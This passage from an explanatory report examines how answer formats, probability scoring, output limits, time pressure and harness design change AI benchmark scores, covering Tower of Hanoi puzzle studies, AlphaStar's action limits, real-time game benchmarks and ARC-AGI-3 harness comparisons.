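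Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap. If the chatbots could answer 71% of the questions without guessing and picked at random on the rest, they would score about 77% with five options. The options must account for the other ten points in some other way, perhaps by letting the chatbots rule out implausible answers, indicating how precise an answer to give, or supplying useful words for a web search.

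The weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, scored 22 points lower without answer options, compared with 11 for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for Grok 4. Guessing alone would make weaker chatbots lose more, because a chatbot that knows half of the answers gains ten points by guessing among five options, while one that knows 90% gains two.

The pattern also helps to explain why the ranking stayed the same. Removing the options lowered the weaker chatbots' scores more, which tended to widen gaps that were already large. In Suzgun and colleagues' main two-week test, accuracy ranged from 69% to 96%. The seven medical systems passed between 5 and 8 of 32 cases, which is too close to establish a ranking. A ranking can therefore stay the same across formats when models are very unequal and still be unreliable for choosing between similar ones.

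### Four versions of the same item

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings for each format. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. The nine-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B solved 77% of the test items in at least one format but only 12% in all four.

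Guessing could account for much of the 77%, so the figure doesn't show that the model had the knowledge to answer that many items and that awkward formats hid most of it. Guessing every time would solve half of the true/false items, about 16% of the multiple-choice items with four options, and about 58% of items in at least one of those two formats. The 12% is a much safer sign of knowledge, although it excludes items where the model has the knowledge but can't express it in one of the formats.

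Training experiments gave clearer evidence that a model's skill with a format can improve separately from its other abilities. When Liu and colleagues trained the model only on multiple-choice questions, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, but the proportion of items it solved in all four formats stayed at 12%. Training on all four formats raised that proportion to 20%. A developer who trains heavily on multiple-choice questions could improve a model's benchmark scores without making its knowledge more usable elsewhere.

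### Probabilities and stated answers

An evaluator can test a language model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences, without asking it for an answer. The model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next, and the evaluator can combine these into a probability for a whole sentence. To test grammar, the evaluator can take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and check whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

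Hu and Frank compared this with a prompt that showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For reasoning problems, they compared the answer a model wrote with the fixed answer it gave the highest probability. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. A model may give $1.50 a higher probability than $3 but still write something else, because neither answer is the most probable continuation.

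They called the difference between the less and more demanding methods the *demand gap*. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. The gap shrank reliably with size in three of the four areas. The exception was reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer, where larger models often strongly preferred that answer. The gap also didn't shrink clearly in every family of models. Pythia and OLMo models of all sizes scored near chance when asked about grammar, which left little room for a trend.

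Hu and Frank tested one OLMo model at ten points during its training. The probability method showed that the model could predict words well long before direct questions did. An evaluator who used only direct questions would therefore have dated the ability too late. The model had never learned to follow instructions, so the gap may partly reflect that it lacked the extensive practice at answering questions that chatbots get.

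The same contrast was behind a dispute about whether language models know grammar. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three models to judge sentences and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) by comparing probabilities for sentence pairs based on the same test sentences. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models performed at or near the maximum on most constructions by this measure. The exception was sentences with nested clauses, like Chomsky's example about the boy whom the students recognised, on which people were also close to chance. The differences in probability also strongly predicted people's judgements.

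A bias towards "yes" can hide a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether a grammatical sentence is grammatical and 0.7 when asked the same about an ungrammatical one. It will answer "yes" to both and score 50%, although "yes" is more probable for the grammatical sentence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) measured this difference in probability as well as the answers. Comparing the probability of "yes" between the two sentences removes a constant bias, for much the same reason that d′ does not depend on the cut-off.

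Both sides' results can be correct. The probabilities are good evidence that the models had learned most of the grammatical distinctions, so the poor answers didn't show that this knowledge was missing. But someone who wanted a model to check students' sentences one at a time would have had good reason to worry about those answers, because a model that can tell which of two sentences is better can still be very bad at deciding whether a single sentence is acceptable.

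### When probabilities hide an ability

With newer open models, using probabilities doesn't always give the more favourable results. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models, including several from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, on multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways. In one, the model saw all the options and chose a letter. In the other, it saw only the question, and the evaluators took the option whose text had the highest probability under the model, after adjusting for length. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) calls these *symbol* and *cloze* scoring, and notes that cloze scoring isn't really multiple choice, because the model never sees the options together.

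| Benchmark | Choosing a letter | Probability of the option's text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (completing a practical task) | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Neither method is consistently easier for models. A question such as "Which of these is a renewable energy source?" requires comparing the options, which is easier when they appear in the prompt. Continuing a passage is close to what models do in training, and having to turn the continuation into a letter makes the task harder. HellaSwag has four options per question, so a score of 34.4% is only about nine points above guessing, and an evaluator who used letters alone might conclude that these models were poor at predicting what usually happens next. A few worked examples in the prompt narrowed the differences but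 often didn't remove them.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small program to choose the better format for each question. It raised average scores on three continuation benchmarks by about 6 to 7 points above the better of the two fixed formats. The researchers see this as revealing hidden ability, but the program also received the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to choose A, for instance, the program could learn to use letters whenever A is correct, which would raise the score without any improvement in the model's ability. The gains would be more convincing if the program achieved them without that information. When people wrote rules for choosing the format from the wording of each question, average scores fell on eight of nine benchmarks, by as much as 17 points.

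Probability scoring has another disadvantage with models that work through a problem before they answer. Multiplying two large numbers takes several steps, and a model that can write them down may succeed even if it initially gives the correct product a low probability. This may be why picking the most probable option agreed so poorly (0.07) with written answers to the MATH problems. Writing was an extra demand on Hu and Frank's small models, but it can help a model that reasons in text, at least until the working becomes too long to write out.

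## Limits on answer length, time and controls

A model that has to write out every step of a solution may fail because the answer is too long. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, alongside models that answer directly. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Critics replied that the models had run out of space to write their answers.

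"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on four puzzles that get harder with more pieces. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two groups of checkers, and in Blocks World, the solver restacks blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per try. It had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

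On small puzzles, the direct models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored almost zero on large ones. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less working, although they had most of their allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason through such problems.

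### How many disks fit

With n disks, the solver must move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. The table assumes that a model needs ten tokens to write each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
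| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a budget of 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the full list of Tower of Hanoi moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Failures at 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in a revised version of their paper. But the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the budget had room for the whole list about 25 times.

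Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, originally put the limit at seven or eight disks, which is where the collapse began. They assumed that a model had to repeat the full sequence at every step, so the output grew with the square of the number of moves. The prompt required only a complete list of moves with each attempted solution, which is far shorter. In a second version of their comment, they assumed ten tokens a move and put the limit at 12 or 13 disks. They conceded that the collapse came well before that, and argued instead that models choose to stop.

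Their evidence for this included a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. A model that stops early leaves a list that is legal but unfinished, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, only about 500 tokens into the list. Similarly, *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model's solution for seven disks that broke a rule at move 23 of 127. Expecting a long answer might still make a model less careful, which would fit the shrinking amount of working. That would be a failure of effort, like that of the marmosets that lost interest during a memory test.

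Small errors also add up over a long list of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.7% of the time will complete 31 moves without an error 91% of the time, but 255 moves only 46% of the time and 1,023 moves 5% of the time. A steady error rate could therefore look like a sudden loss of ability, but it doesn't fit these results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the same error rate would give it about 66% with eight disks, but it scored close to zero. Its errors must have become more frequent as the number of disks grew, perhaps because it had to keep track of more unfinished steps, as a reader does with Chomsky's nested clauses.

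### Shorter answers and solvable puzzles

Models still failed when asked for only one or a few moves at a time, which is evidence against answer length being the problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves per prompt, starting each prompt from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had models make one move at a time, showed them the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves. Performance collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote the whole list of moves at once, and the models often went round in loops.

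These replies are evidence against the length explanation, but each changed more than the length. A model that writes the full list can follow a familiar pattern from the start, but one given a position from the middle of the puzzle has to work out where it is in the pattern. Su and colleagues also ran each condition only once, with models that answer directly.

Opus and Lawsen had a stronger case about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to find one. Their revised paper leaves those cases out. They replied that their models had mostly failed by three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

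Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable cases. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, and it solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. With a four-person boat, two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings but hardly any search. The same model failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks but could write nearly 200 correct moves when the pattern was simple, so length alone doesn't explain its failures.

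### A program in place of the moves

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials. Writing out the moves would have taken more than five times the 64,000-token budget.

Writing a program that solves Tower of Hanoi and carrying out the moves are different abilities. A pupil who can explain long division may still make a mistake when dividing a 30-digit number. The program is evidence that a model knows the general method, or at least remembers it, since solutions are common in programming textbooks. The list of moves tests whether the model can apply the method many times without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test this second ability, and compared using a program to using software in an exam on integration by hand.

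They also put the method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models collapsed at about the same point as before. This suggests that the models had trouble following the method rather than finding it. The same experiment with Checker Jumping is less informative because the method given was to try moves and undo the ones that led nowhere, which can take more work by hand than spotting the pattern. All these results come from 2025 models, so they are better evidence about how to design a test than about what current models can do.

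A fairer test of problem-solving would require a program the model is unlikely to have seen. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong models struggled to write programs that could play 16 games. Asking for a program is therefore not always an easier version of the same test.

### Slowing AlphaStar down

Speed can also make a machine look better than it is. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands many units in real time. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties from the game, whereas a person has to move a camera around the map to see them. AlphaStar could also take up to 50 actions in five seconds. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*,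 mostly agreed with complaints that it won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any person could.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's average rate of action, but critics thought the cap was too loose. Averages can mislead because professionals often press the same key several times to give one command, so their counts include many wasted actions. A program with the same average can make every action useful and concentrate its actions in the moments that decide a battle.

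In October 2019 DeepMind (2019) announced a version of AlphaStar that saw the game through a camera and had stricter limits, set with the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch. One of AlphaStar's lead researchers told Rock Paper Shotgun (*We spoke to Google about their AI*) that it could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that it still ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Wünsch approved the conditions, but he was also one of the paper's authors. The result shows that AlphaStar could play very well without its earlier speed, but not how much that speed had contributed to the 2018 wins, because DeepMind had also changed the training.

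Vinyals and colleagues trained simplified versions of AlphaStar under different limits on its controls. Tighter limits made it play much worse, and looser ones somewhat worse. The researchers suggest that the faster versions spent their training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. A limit on the controls can therefore change what a machine learns as well as what it can show.

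Some players thought action rates were the wrong thing to argue about. A former semi-professional, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, wrote that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very fast. Canaan et al. (2019) went further and argued that no game allows a fair comparison, because a fair one would require a machine that is almost human in body, mind and social life. This standard seems too strict for narrower claims. For instance, if AlphaStar wins with fewer useful actions than its opponent, acting faster can't be the reason.

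### Games that wait and games that don't

Language models usually have the opposite problem, because the game may have changed by the time they choose an action. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten video games from the 1990s that ran in real time, and on three of those games in a version that paused until the model responded. The best models completed 0.48% of the real-time benchmark and 1.6% of the paused one.

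Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each completed 4.8% of *Kirby's Dream Land*, with or without pausing, and reached no checkpoint in any other game. Their average score was 1.6% with pausing and 0.48% without it only because the first average covers three games and the second covers ten. Pausing did help GPT-4o, which went from 0% to 4.8% on *Kirby*, but each model played each game only once.

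Zhang and colleagues also tested the controls separately with practice games. In one, Gemini and Claude clicked on all ten targets. When they had to drag a marker along a path, Claude managed one of ten and Gemini none, although a researcher completed the task through the same interface. A low score on a game that requires dragging would therefore be weak evidence that either model plans poorly.

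Later benchmarks run the same games at different speeds. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) contains 100 small games, including one in which the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them at normal speed, 17% at four times slower, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% when the game paused. This is Bitterman's systematic variation applied to time, and it shows that the model's slow responses caused most of its failures. At 64 times slower, a model that takes ten seconds to respond falls only 0.16 seconds behind in game time. Astra still scored 18 points lower at that speed than when the game paused, so some of the games evidently stay hard as long as anything is moving.

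Pausing also does more than remove the need for speed. Aggarwal and Welleck made a version of each game that didn't require quick action. Among these versions, pausing still raised the smaller GPT-6 Luna's pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on those that required it to follow changes over time. Simpler controls helped Luna less, raising its score on the real-time games with pausing from 29.8% to 33.2%.

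*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) compared paused and live play on 120 browser games, grouped by what happens if the player does nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol played them through two harnesses. One allowed a single action per reply, and the other also let the model send a sequence of actions or write a program that watched the screen and played by itself. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Type of game | Single actions, paused | Single actions, live | With programs, paused | With programs, live |
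|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing is dangerous | 56.7 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| Doing nothing wastes time | 55.8 | 37.5 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Game waits for each move | 55.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| All games | 56.1 | 38.3 | 73.1 | 68.6 |

The games that wait for each move, as those in ARC-AGI-3 do, serve as a control. A live clock shouldn't lower scores in these games, and it didn't. In the dangerous games, the live clock lowered scores by 40 points when the model played with single actions.

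Programs helped even when the game paused, so they did more than compensate for slowness. Each model had at most 100 replies per game, and 208 of the 222 live failures with single actions occurred because the model had used them all. When Zhao and colleagues allowed 300 replies in one set of games, live success in that set rose from 37.5% to 55.0%.

Restarts also helped much more when the model could write programs. On the dangerous games, it won 11.7% of the time without a restart when it could write programs and 8.3% when it couldn't. With up to 20 restarts, those rates rose to 54.2% and 15.8%. The 54.2% score is good evidence that the model can improve a program after watching it fail, but weak evidence that it can react quickly. Astra's live score on the small games also rose from 9% to 31% when it could write code. For the moving keyboard, its code found the keys and clicked them within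 200 milliseconds.

### When slowness belongs to the ability

Whether to pause the game depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Choi (2020), one of AlphaStar's developers, points out in the thesis *AlphaStar* that chess without a time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while a limit of a microsecond per move makes it a contest in writing efficient code. Neither is much like the game people play, so the time limit is part of what makes chess a test of planning.

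When a claim is about planning or understanding, slowness is a confound and the game should pause. When it is about driving a car or playing StarCraft against people, a decision that would otherwise be correct is wrong if it comes too late. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) argues that agents in general must make judgements that are timely as well as logical. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) warns that scores from paused games may not predict how well a model plays when the game keeps moving. The clerical tests that transferred poorly from paper to computer raise the same issue for people, because those tests measure speed.

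Network and server queue delays are usually a confound even in a real-time test, because they aren't part of the model. *OmniGameArena* (2026) therefore counted only the model's own computing time on the game clock, and excluded models whose computing time it couldn't separate from these delays. GPT-5.5 had the highest average win rate even though it took about 16 seconds per decision, compared with four to seven for the others, so a slow model can win if its decisions are good enough.

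The model's speed is harder to classify because it depends on the chips that run it. Zhao and colleagues simulated faster and slower text generation, and Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at high effort, with programs allowed, ranged from 31.3% to 62.5%. Reporting results at several speeds, as Aggarwal and Welleck did, lets readers find the speed closest to their own use.

Performance under time pressure also depends on training. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), a model trained in games that waited for it to act lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure, while models trained under time pressure kept much more of theirs. A model's poor score in a live game may therefore reflect a lack of training in when to stop thinking and act.

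## Memory, tools and the software around a model

In Zhao and colleagues' browser games, GPT-6.1 Sol won 38% of live games through one harness and 69% through another. A harness does several jobs during a test, and a poor choice in any of them can lower a capable model's score.

By itself, a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Suppose a model has to find and fix a bug in a program. The harness first builds the *context*, which is the text the model receives for this request: the instructions, the latest output and some or all of the history. It also lists the tools the model can use, perhaps one that opens files and one that runs the program. When the model replies, the harness looks for an action it recognises in the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the history and builds the next context. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or when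 the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

The model can fail at any of these points for reasons that have little to do with programming. The harness may have cut the file containing the bug out of the history. It may offer no way to run the program, so the model has to guess whether its fix works. If the harness carries out the last action named in a reply, it may press up when the model writes "I'll press left, not up". A limit on steps may stop a model that was close to finishing.

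Reasoning models add another choice, because they write private working before each reply. The harness can keep this working in the context for later steps or drop it. If the harness drops it, the model can see its earlier actions but not the reasoning behind them.

### Games with no instructions

The clearest case comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are limited to at most five keys, an undo action and selecting a cell, so that the difficulty lies in the logic of the game. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

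People saw the grid on a screen and used buttons or a keyboard. Models received it as text, with a symbol for each cell's colour. The people had no scratch pad and no way to run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report on the benchmark, explains how a player's actions become a score. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it. The score for a level is then

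(baseline / player's actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a player who gets stuck after three levels can score at most 40%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think and run code without adding to its count. A model that can write a simulation of the game can try a thousand plans there, and only the moves it then makes in the game itself are counted.

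Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, but OpenAI later estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored only 48%.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four frontier models tested on the semi-private games at launch, with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

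The foundation's official tests used a minimal harness, in the sense used here, although the foundation described them as using none. Some software still had to send the grids, extract the action from each reply and determine what the model would see next. It gave every model the same short prompt, which included an instruction to win and the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

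It also stopped a model that had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The report calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%. The effect may be larger than that, because levels come in order, and a model that needed six times the baseline to work out level 2 would also lose its chance to play the later levels well.

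### Why ARC Prize kept special harnesses out

ARC Prize wanted its official scores to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. A harness can undermine this by containing the designer's own solutions. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness might also contain general strategies for this style of game, in which case its score would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

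The foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then ran those harnesses on the whole public set, including games the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its own history by writing Python code. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without it.

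ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do well on games their designers have seen but not on others. These two examples are weak evidence for that, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The Duke harness seems to have transferred to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The TR87 result also supports the report's separate claim that models could cope with the text grids, because Opus 4.6 must have been able to read them, at least on that game.

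Despite the ban, ARC Prize expected harness research to matter. It predicted that the best general ideas would move from outside software into the models' own services, just as step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and later became part of the models.

### Two settings and a threefold gain

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but it had to work out the game again before each move.

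The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the context can hold at most 42 grids, and one move can produce several grids if it triggers an animation. People need about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of one public game. A model that took the same number of actions would no longer have the start of the level in its context by the time it finished.

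OpenAI instead kept the private reasoning from one step to the next and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI changed both harness settings at once and gives no separate score for either, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also had an obvious interest in a higher score. But the two settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products, so ARC Prize's objection to handcrafted strategies doesn't apply. OpenAI's models are trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A harness that removes this reasoning tests them under conditions that are rare in ordinary use, and without something every human player had.

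In the same month, a group with a harness called Schema reported much higher scores. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe how it makes the model write the rules of each game as a program. The harness tests the program against what has happened so far, and the model revises it and plans its moves inside it. This gives three scores for Sol on the same 25 games:

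| Harness | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema scored about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The Schema scores are somewhat inflated by reruns. If Sol scored below 80 on a game, the group reran it at a higher reasoning effort (a setting for how much working the model does) and kept the better result. A player who wins a game half the time will win at least one of two attempts 75% of the time. Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus 4.8 had done badly, so the Claude score combines results from two models. Reruns can hardly explain Sol's rise from 13% to 95%, though, so most of that gain must have come from the harness.

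Schema is closer to what ARC Prize wanted to exclude, because its designers built it for this benchmark. Anyone can study the public games, so Schema's scores on them don't show that it would work as well on new ones. ARC Prize's competition, which uses the fully private games, provides better evidence that specialised harnesses can transfer. A small open model from Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in July. It played by writing and running Python, in a set-up ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. By December the same team had won the competition with 72.56%.

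Another entry shows how hard it can be to credit such a result to the harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts while it played. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. But the system also recorded the model's behaviour in that harness for further training, and one of the selected entries switched to specially trained weights after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many choices working together. To isolate the contribution of the files, the entry would have to be rerun without each of those choices.

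### One model, two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize began reporting two official scores. Its *standard harness* gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. Its *provider adapter* uses the memory features each provider built for its own model, which for OpenAI are preserved reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the new model's results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

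| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raised the score by between 36 and 81 points and was cheaper at every level. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. (Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, no run on these games should cost more than $10,000. All 12 did.)

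TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, so more effort could add at most 3.3 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning effort matters little once a model has a good memory. Harder games might have revealed a larger effect.

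In the bottom row, effort was set to none, so Astra should have produced little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. The adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points, so most of that gain probably came from how it handled the rest of the conversation. At higher effort, the preserved reasoning may have mattered more.

Each figure comes from a single run. The fall from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little reasoning may be due to chance, or low effort may have led Astra to keep worse notes. Under the standard harness, a model depends heavily on its notes, and Astra wrote very compact ones in a shorthand it had invented for objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. The score of 62.7% therefore partly measures note-taking. ARC Prize accepts this because it thinks a truly general AI should solve the games under these conditions.

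ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. On a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had nothing similar. The adapter doesn't raise that problem. Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

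### Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gave the model's score as 99.9%. News reports then compared this with Sol's 7.8% from two months before, which suggests a gain of 92 points from one model to the next. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, later explained that the scores came from different harnesses. Only three of the four scores needed for a proper comparison are available:

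| Semi-private games | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The new model gained 55 points in the first column, and the new harness added 37 in the bottom row. Crediting the model with 55 of the 92 points and the harness with 37 assumes that we change the model first. If we change the harness first, the division depends on the missing score.

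We can make a rough guess from OpenAI's July result. On the public games, the two settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, or added 25 points. Applying the same multiple or the same increase to 7.8% gives about 22% or 33%. Astra's lead with the adapter would then be between 67 and 77 points. Whichever way we divide the 92 points, the model accounts for more than half. Astra was a large improvement on Sol, but the popular comparison exaggerated it.

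Even the 55 points may not be entirely due to the model, because the standard harness may have changed too. OpenAI described the July version as cutting off the oldest messages. In September, ARC Prize described a harness that lets a model carry notes forward throughout a game, but didn't say whether the code had changed. If Astra could keep notes that Sol would have lost, some of its lead came from better software. Running Sol again in the September harness would show whether this happened.

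The scores also come from different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% and Schema's 95.35% are from the public set, while Astra's scores are from the semi-private set. According to the original report, the public games are easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Until it is clear which set is harder, and for which models, a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the other.

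In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had recently achieved. The scores are not directly comparable, because Sol's came from OpenAI's own harness and the public games, while Opus 5's was an official score. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with settings chosen by Anthropic.

### The December results

By December, ARC Prize had tested several newer models both ways. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The table's adapter score for Fable 5.2 is inferred from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists 97.7% for it without naming the harness but gives the adapter scores for the other two models.

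| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness but trails Astra by two with the adapters, where all three models score so close to the maximum that their order means little. The standard harness separates them by up to 31 points, so it is more useful for ranking if the evaluator wants to compare how well models manage with only their own notes.

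Fable 5.2 may be better at the games, write better notes, or depend less than the others on reasoning that the harness drops. These scores can't distinguish between those explanations. The adapter column also covers more than one harness, because each provider supplies its own memory features. A model could therefore score higher because its provider's features produce better summaries.

### Smaller effects on other tests

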